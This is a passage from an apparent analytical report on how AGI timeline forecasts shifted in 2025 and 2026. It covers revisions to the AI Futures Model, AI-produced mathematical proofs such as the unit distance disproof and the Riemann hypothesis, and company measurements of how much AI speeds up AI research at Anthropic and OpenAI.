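|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can replace programmers | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
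| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The two-year item includes correcting the bug that titotal found and an assumption the group hadn't noticed it was making, that improvements to AI software do not get harder to find. The group said that better modelling changed its dates more than new evidence did. The later dates were therefore weak evidence that AI had slowed down.

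The new dates were also sensitive to assumptions. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with steady doubling, his date for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed a doubling time of four months, the date moved up to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the one input that controls acceleration could shift the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

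### Later dates in 2025

Expectations had been high at the start of 2025, just after OpenAI announced o3. 80,000 Hours recalls that in January Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years. Altman gave no date, so nobody can check his statement as a forecast. Hassabis's period runs to 2030 and Amodei's to about the start of 2028. All three run companies that depend on investors' enthusiasm, but they had also seen models that the public had not.

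On Metaculus, the forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during the year. To resolve the question, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to catch it out
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions
- average at least 90% on MMLU, with no subject below 75%
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first try

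An AI that did nearly all human cognitive work could still fail with the model car, so this date may be later than the date of AGI in this report's sense. Forecast dates depend a good deal on the question asked. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combined figure from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, that put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%.

Some of the 28-month slip would have happened without any news. When a year passes without AGI, the probability forecasters had given to that year moves to later years. If they had given 5% to 2025 and about 7% to each year near the median, the median would move by about four months, which leaves about 24 months of the slip to be explained in some other way.

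80,000 Hours attributes the shift to later dates partly to disappointment with reasoning models. Many people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would make models good at messy tasks such as organising an event, just as training on human preferences had improved models in general. By late 2025 this had not happened. One senior employee of an AI company said this had lengthened his timeline because it ruled out one route to very fast progress. Forecasters also gave more weight to old doubts, namely that companies do much more than write code and that, as the easy discoveries run out, a company may need AI's help just to maintain its pace.

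AI Futures has published the history of its two main forecasters' medians for AGI, which puts the changes of 2025 in proportion:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

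Both men made the largest changes to their forecasts before any reasoning model existed. Their medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and four years apart by 2026.

### Earlier dates in 2026

The mood changed again within weeks, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October that AI agents would need another decade, and two months later that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin knew of no progress on the commonly discussed obstacles, such as AI's inability to keep learning on the job. He explains the change by saying that models had become a little less likely to fail at each step, until handing over a whole project was quicker than doing it oneself.

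AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the group added two more ways of estimating that date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up their programmers. For the second, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* subtracts 1 from the speed-up and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, the level needed at 20 times and the doubling time at five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028.

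Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to each, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

The sharpest revision came on 10 November 2026. Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic's research was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

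All the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. On 6 November, Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR's findings shortened many other people's timelines.

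Forecasters are right to revise a model heavily if something it gave less than a 4% chance did happen. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for only about a 1.2-times acceleration, which would be much less surprising. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The new dates may be right, but they depend heavily on one uncertain measurement at one company.

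### Forecasts that have come due

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of their scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, when more data had come in, and to between 70% and 90% in August. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model reached 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. The scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", was close to what happened, but its account of mid-2026, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, was not. The authors graded these predictions themselves, and the result depends on which predictions they include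 and how they average the grades.

A larger group made predictions for 2025 in a survey at the start of that year. 80,000 Hours describes the participants as fairly bullish about AI and reports that their forecasts of benchmark scores were about right on average. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, where they expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year and the actual best was 81%. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow two and a half times, to $16 billion, but it grew almost fivefold, to $30 billion. In the Metaculus tournament for 2019 to 2023, by contrast, forecasters underestimated benchmarks and slightly overestimated economic effects.

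Accurate benchmark forecasts do not show that the forecasters are right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores. But it notes that people can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about the value of those benchmarks. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Ege Erdil co-founded.

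Some cautious forecasts have fared worse. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days and concluded that AI was four years from doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected that by early 2027 AI would usually succeed at tasks that take a company's research engineer a full day. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that length by February 2026, about a year sooner. He also expected Anthropic's prediction to have clearly failed by mid-2027, and that forecast is still open.

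### How much of the swing was mood

AI's measured progress was much steadier than people's expectations. Wiblin notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its faster, post-2024 rate through both the pessimism of late 2025 and the excitement that followed. GPT-5 was in line with the trend, though the public considered it a flop in August 2025. Anyone who moved their date back because progress seemed to have stalled was reacting to the public mood rather than to a measured slowdown.

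Other reasons for later dates were better because they rested on evidence. Progress in mathematics carried over only weakly to messy tasks, and METR found that AI had slowed experienced developers down. The METR finding was one of Lifland's reasons for moving his date from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. The biggest reason *AI 2027* moved its dates later, though, was the discovery of its own mistakes.

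The evidence for bringing the expected dates forward in 2026 was stronger. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had said that if AI revenue grew fourfold or more during 2026, that would point to shorter timelines, and if it grew twofold or less, to longer ones. By July, Wiblin reported, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined annual revenue rate of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Because Kokotajlo set this test in advance, he can't have chosen it to justify a later change of view.

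In the same post, however, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and that he expected his next revision to shorten them. By conservation of expected evidence, someone who expects to revise an estimate in a particular direction should already have revised it. He left his median unchanged, and in April he brought his date for an automated coder forward by more than a year.

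Extrapolating from short periods exaggerates the swings further. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that AI companies' revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if it kept growing 4.1-fold a year. Seven months later, Wiblin extrapolated Anthropic's growth over the previous few months and found that its revenue would equal world output by early 2028. He offered this to show how extreme the short-term trend was, not as a forecast.

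Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year over the first half of 2026, and he thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. This is a smaller change than the headlines suggested, and it seems about right for the evidence available in July.

### Why forecasters still disagree

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who works for the US government, had earlier argued that AI would take off slowly. In March 2026, in a personal statement that Wiblin quotes, he wrote that a fairly rapid takeoff might be about to begin. He added that there was now no strong numerical evidence against the early arrival of transformative AI, and that forecasters were "flying blind". He called timelines of one to four years consistent with existing trends, which is weaker than calling them likely.

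Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast earlier in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it has advanced in mathematics.

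Erdil remains among the more sceptical forecasters. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month, he gave 2040 as his median for full automation. But he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, well-known critics of the current approach, used to think that AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all. By January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, even they thought it was probably about ten years off.

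The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens once AI can do all the coding. Wiblin points out that nobody knows how many other skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help. It might have to match the insight of the best researchers, or it might manage with mediocre judgement and enormous numbers of fast AI workers. It may also need to learn from far fewer examples than it does now. If research is limited by the supply of computers for experiments, Anthropic could replace its whole staff with AI and only double its rate of progress. By Mowshowitz's account, however, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop the acceleration.

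People on both sides have reason to watch the years from 2028 to 2032. AI companies have grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from the rest of the economy. 80,000 Hours calculates that at current growth rates, few of these resources will be left to take by about 2032, when training a single model might cost $1 trillion or more. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress would probably slow, because it would depend on how fast the world can build new chip factories. This is one reason a forecaster can expect AGI within a few years and still think there is a real chance it will take decades. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2030, but he gave a 6% chance that it would not arrive by 2050.

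## Mathematical proofs by AI and what they say about other work

In sixteen months, AI went from problems set for school students to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results changed Dwarkesh Patel's forecast. The proofs are correct, but people disagree about how much we can learn from them about work that computers can't check.

### From competition to research

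In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a reasoning model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Both models solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and scored 35 out of 42 points. AIME answers are just numbers, but Olympiad contestants have to write proofs, and the models wrote theirs in ordinary language for human markers to grade.

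On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős had posed the problem in 1946 and later offered $500 for settling it. The announcement made it harder to treat the Olympiad medals as weak evidence about research. A sceptic could reasonably have done so before, because an Olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, while a research problem may have no solution within reach of existing methods.

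### How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from a grid by choosing a longer distance and then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. In a large grid of whole-number points, a typical point has 12 others at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those distances 1, which gives about 6n pairs. At a distance of √1105, a typical point has 32 others, which gives about 16n pairs.

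In larger grids, points can have more neighbours at the same distance, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed δ and infinitely many values of n. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

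Each point of the grid can stand for a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model's construction replaces these numbers with members of richer number systems, called number fields, which form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. Each coordinate of this space is itself a plane. In the right kind of field, many elements have size exactly 1 in every coordinate, so adding one of them to a lattice point moves the point by one unit in each coordinate. Projecting the lattice onto one of the planes turns every such move into a pair of points one unit apart. Erdős had used more and more prime numbers within one number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used number systems with more and more dimensions.

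Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), traces most of the proof's parts to earlier work. The method for finding many elements of size 1 resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Golod and Shafarevich had shown that suitable number systems exist in infinite towers, and three other mathematicians had shown how to control the primes in them. The new step was to let the dimension grow.

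OpenAI had given a collection of Erdős's problems to the model, a general-purpose reasoning model it had not trained specially for mathematics, to see whether it could contribute to research. The number theorist Arul Shankar, one of the nine, read the model's chain of thought and found that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. It ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, at one point wrote "Number fields deserve a closer look", and became methodical once it reached the idea that worked.

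Mathematicians had missed the construction for several reasons. Most believed Erdős's conjecture, so they tried to prove it. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers writes that he never thought of trying to disprove it. Sawin explains that the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to pick one richer number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives Erdős's old bound again, so one sees no reason in the calculation to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in number fields of limited dimension. He had thought of letting the dimension grow, but it struck him as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails.

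Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble them before the model produced its proof. On this account, the model's advantages were broad knowledge and persistence with an unpromising idea.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematicians checked the unit distance proof by reading it. Computers checked most of the later results using Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can verify step by step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

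| Result | What it states | Who or what found it | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (September) | In the standard equations of fluid flow, a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time | About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model | Lean |
| Local smoothing (October) | Waves can focus only up to a certain sharpness, on average over time | OpenAI's models | Lean |
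| Riemann hypothesis (November) | The number of primes below any point stays very close to a known estimate | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude | Several independent Lean checkers |
| Matrix multiplication (November) | Multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, and no fewer | OpenAI's AI | Lean; outside researchers also re-proved the fast method |
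| Invariant subspace (December) | Some operator on an infinite-dimensional space maps no smaller closed subspace, except the trivial one, into itself | An unreleased Anthropic model | Anthropic's researchers and computer proof checkers |

Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had its model attempt all the unsolved ones after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports.

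About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems, collected the most useful insights from each group and shared them with the rest. The proof came 88 hours after the start, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates the cost at several million dollars.

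The strategy came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows so that their sum breaks down. Their method needed a force that was not smooth, and the AI removed that last obstacle. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been using AI on closely related problems for almost a year, partly through OpenAI's products. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw their work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models. Outsiders therefore can't be sure how independently the model worked. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own in November.

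Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis implies, for example, that the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, which is about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude could not settle the hypothesis, though it improved a related result while trying. In October an AI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge then guided the search for the full proof, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

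The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody has a readable version. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the local smoothing proof, which also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

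The matrix result surprised specialists in a different way. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* that decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes about a trillion steps. An exponent of 2.25 reduces that to about a billion, ignoring constant factors, which can be enormous.

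The invariant subspace proof is only five pages long, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026). So not all of AI's recent proofs depend on being longer than a human could manage.

### Whether AI still lacks insight

When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result on a call, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his "world view", and was relieved to learn the next day that it had found a counterexample. He reasoned that a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things until one worked, but that a proof would have needed a major new idea.

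Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid and let the number systems grow. He guessed that a famous human proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer list.

Others agreed that something was missing. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, thought that well-known open problems can rarely be solved by a clever argument without new theory. Before the autumn, Patel had also interviewed the mathematician Terence Tao. The interview has chapters on AI making papers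 broader but not deeper and on human–AI teams leading mathematics for a lot longer.

The autumn's results refuted the simplest of these doubts, that AI can find counterexamples but not proofs. The Navier–Stokes and invariant subspace results are constructions, the kind Gowers found less alarming. But the proofs of local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis establish general statements, and the matrix proof rules out every method faster than n^2.25. Gowers had bet in May that progress would not level off and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than they had looked, and he was right within six months.

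It is harder to say whether AI now has deep ideas of its own. Nobody can read the Riemann proof, so Gowers's test can't be applied to it. The proof might rest on a few startling ideas or on a vast amount of routine argument. The quasi-Riemann proof is better evidence, because human experts have worked through it. One mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alpöge's proof fits well with the expectation that people and AI would work as teams, but the invariant subspace result does not, because a model found the argument and the researchers only confirmed it.

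AI's abilities are still uneven even within mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) covers the search for elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, with a high rank, which is the number of independent solutions in fractions. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have a limit, and proving one would require an argument about all elliptic curves, while a new record needs only one curve. AI has produced such arguments elsewhere, so this is evidence of a current gap in its abilities, not of a permanent barrier.

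Gowers also pointed out that mathematicians not only solve problems but also build theories, choose definitions and decide which questions are interesting. He guessed that AI would soon be good at these other tasks too, but the autumn's results hardly test that guess, because people had posed all five questions in the table.

### From mathematics to other work

The case for reading the proofs as a sign of AGI is that AI did original work in a field that people thought required insight, and did it much sooner than they expected. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put the unit distance problem on a top-ten list in April and did not expect AI to solve it a month later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still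 expected a proof in 2035. He adds that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign. With earlier results, AI may have been solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

Naming the test in advance makes the evidence stronger, but how far a surprising result should move a forecast depends on how much more likely the result was if AGI is near than if it is far off. Suppose someone had given the proof a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 if AGI is near and a 2% chance if it is far off. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the proof raises a 20% estimate that AGI is near to 56%. Someone else might have said 10% and 8%, believing that mathematics suits AI so well that a proof could come early even if AGI is decades away. The proof would then raise a 20% estimate only to 24%.

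Mathematics seems unusually well suited to AI. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score each attempt, and Lean can now check a whole proof as well as a final answer. Anthropic reports that Claude put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, a task that people had expected to take years. A failed proof also uses only computing time, so a model can fail thousands of times for each success.

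Most other work, like some parts of mathematics, takes longer to judge, and the judgments are less certain. In mid-2026, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough. A computer can confirm at once that a theorem follows from a definition, but the value of the definition depends on what later mathematicians do with it.

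Announcements also leave out most failures. Wood warned that the unit distance result did not show how often AI had produced incorrect proofs. Litt noted that the best autonomous results had come from running models on lists of problems, only some of which they solved. That is a fine way to do mathematics, but the failures matter to an employer who needs one particular job done.

OpenAI argued in May that the skills behind the unit distance proof, such as keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant fields, would be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. OpenAI has an interest in making this claim, and the label "general-purpose" leaves unclear how much of the model's training was on mathematics and code. But the claim is plausible for problems that, like those in mathematics, have a clear goal and a result that experts can check.

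In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) notes that AI has advanced quickly wherever results can be verified, and he expects the same in AI research. He argues that AI that matched the best human researchers could then make so much progress in a year that it would soon match experts in every field. This argument does not require mathematical skill to carry over directly to ordinary jobs. Yudkowsky similarly thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

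This version accepts much of what sceptics say about today's models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a commenter who uses AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel replies that he has himself argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. In his view, AI could remain unable to do most office work right up until it automates the research that would give it those abilities.

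The argument therefore depends on how closely AI research resembles proving theorems. Some parts are very similar, because researchers can measure whether a program runs faster and can use small models to test many ideas with little compute. Other parts are much less similar. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it at full size can take weeks and many chips, so researchers can't run thousands of failed attempts. They also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and they can't check those decisions in advance. The proofs are thus good evidence that AI will take over the parts of AI research where tests are quick and need little compute, and weaker evidence that it can do the rest.

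## Company reports that AI now does part of AI research

Forecasts of AGI within a few years depend more on AI's ability to do AI research than on its ability to do any other kind of work, because a company could use AI that is good at research to build AI that is better at it. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, on where this might lead: "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". The companies call this recursive self-improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that in some economic models, it compresses many years of progress into months.

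The argument depends on how much more work each new generation of AI takes than the last. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop, each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and every generation takes the same amount of work. The second generation then takes 8 months and the third a little over 5, and however many follow, they all arrive within 36 months of the start. If each generation instead takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes 12 months. If the work grows faster than that, progress slows down even though AI helps more each time.

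AI can speed up research without setting off runaway progress. The figures Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 are mostly about the speed-up.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

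Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. The percentage is weaker evidence than the example, because another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded and the engineers chose which tasks to give it.

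Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The goal and scoring are the same for every model, so the improvement is real, but Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the original program was.

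In a harder trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%. However, they worked for 800 hours, roughly ten times as long as the two people. People also chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

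Anthropic thinks its models are weakest at choosing what to try next. To measure this skill, the company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to each of those points and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. It preferred suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, 51% of the time.

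The 64% comes only from moments when the human had made a mistake. In another 127 moments, when the human's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision were either a mistake or a strong move, Claude's choices would be better overall only if researchers made mistakes more than two-thirds of the time. Claude could still be a useful second opinion, although nobody knows during a project which decisions are the mistakes.

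### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October 2025 Sam Altman had set a deadline for the intern and another, March 2028, for an automated AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

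Meeting a deadline announced eleven months earlier is better evidence than an unannounced success. But OpenAI measured the result itself, and its definition sets no minimum success rate and allows human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI followed this on 18 November with a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without help:

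| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the rise may come from knowing better what to hand over. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*).

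At OpenAI, the agents completed just under half of tasks that were two to four hours long, while in METR's tests the best public models complete half of tasks up to 27 hours long. The two sets of tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a gap this large suggests that METR's figure overstates what AI can do unaided in a company's own research.

OpenAI's researchers are nevertheless using agents much more. In mid-August the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and by October the figure was 5.7. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 in October, which fits the finding in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* that this spending was doubling roughly every month. These figures measure the amount of work given to agents rather than its quality, and The Rundown AI reports that researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised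 the agents' judgement.

Anthropic has since reported, using a broader measure, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks already given to its AI, so the two numbers can't be used to tell which company has automated more.

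### From faster coding to faster research

Coding is only part of AI research, and the rest limits how much faster coding can help. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves everything else alone, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If half of a 40-hour project is coding and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, those 20 hours become 2, and the project takes 22 hours instead of 40. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 20 hours.

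| Share of the work that is coding | Coding 4 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |

Once coding takes only 2 hours out of 22, a better coding model can save at most 2 more. Both companies report signs of this. At Anthropic, people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined them.

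In March, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By the formula, a fourfold increase requires AI to have sped up at least 75% of their work. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of the company's staff to be weak evidence, partly because people are bad at estimating such effects.

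OpenAI asked the question in a way that may make the answers harder to inflate. It asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months' access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If they meant that 60% of the team with agents would do as much as the whole team without them, the speed-up is about 1.7 times. The trade was hypothetical, so this figure is also rough.

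Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code that the gain per researcher was plausibly more than twofold. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers had spent half their time on other work, code could at most have doubled before the extra was wasted. Since it rose eightfold, either much of the new code has little value or code that is now easy to produce can replace some of the other work. For example, a researcher might now test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

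METR (2026) published one version of the calculation, which gives a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7 times. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree. AI may take more than twice as many lines to do the same thing, and the extra code may include tools that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Finishing such a tool 20 times as fast adds little value. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview put the overall speed-up of its research "well short of" twofold. This can be true even if individual researchers are more than twice as productive, because the company's progress also depends on its chips.

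### Mythos as a test of the feedback claim

If AI that is good at research quickly leads to better AI, the first company to use such a model should show signs of this. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, before the company announced it in April.

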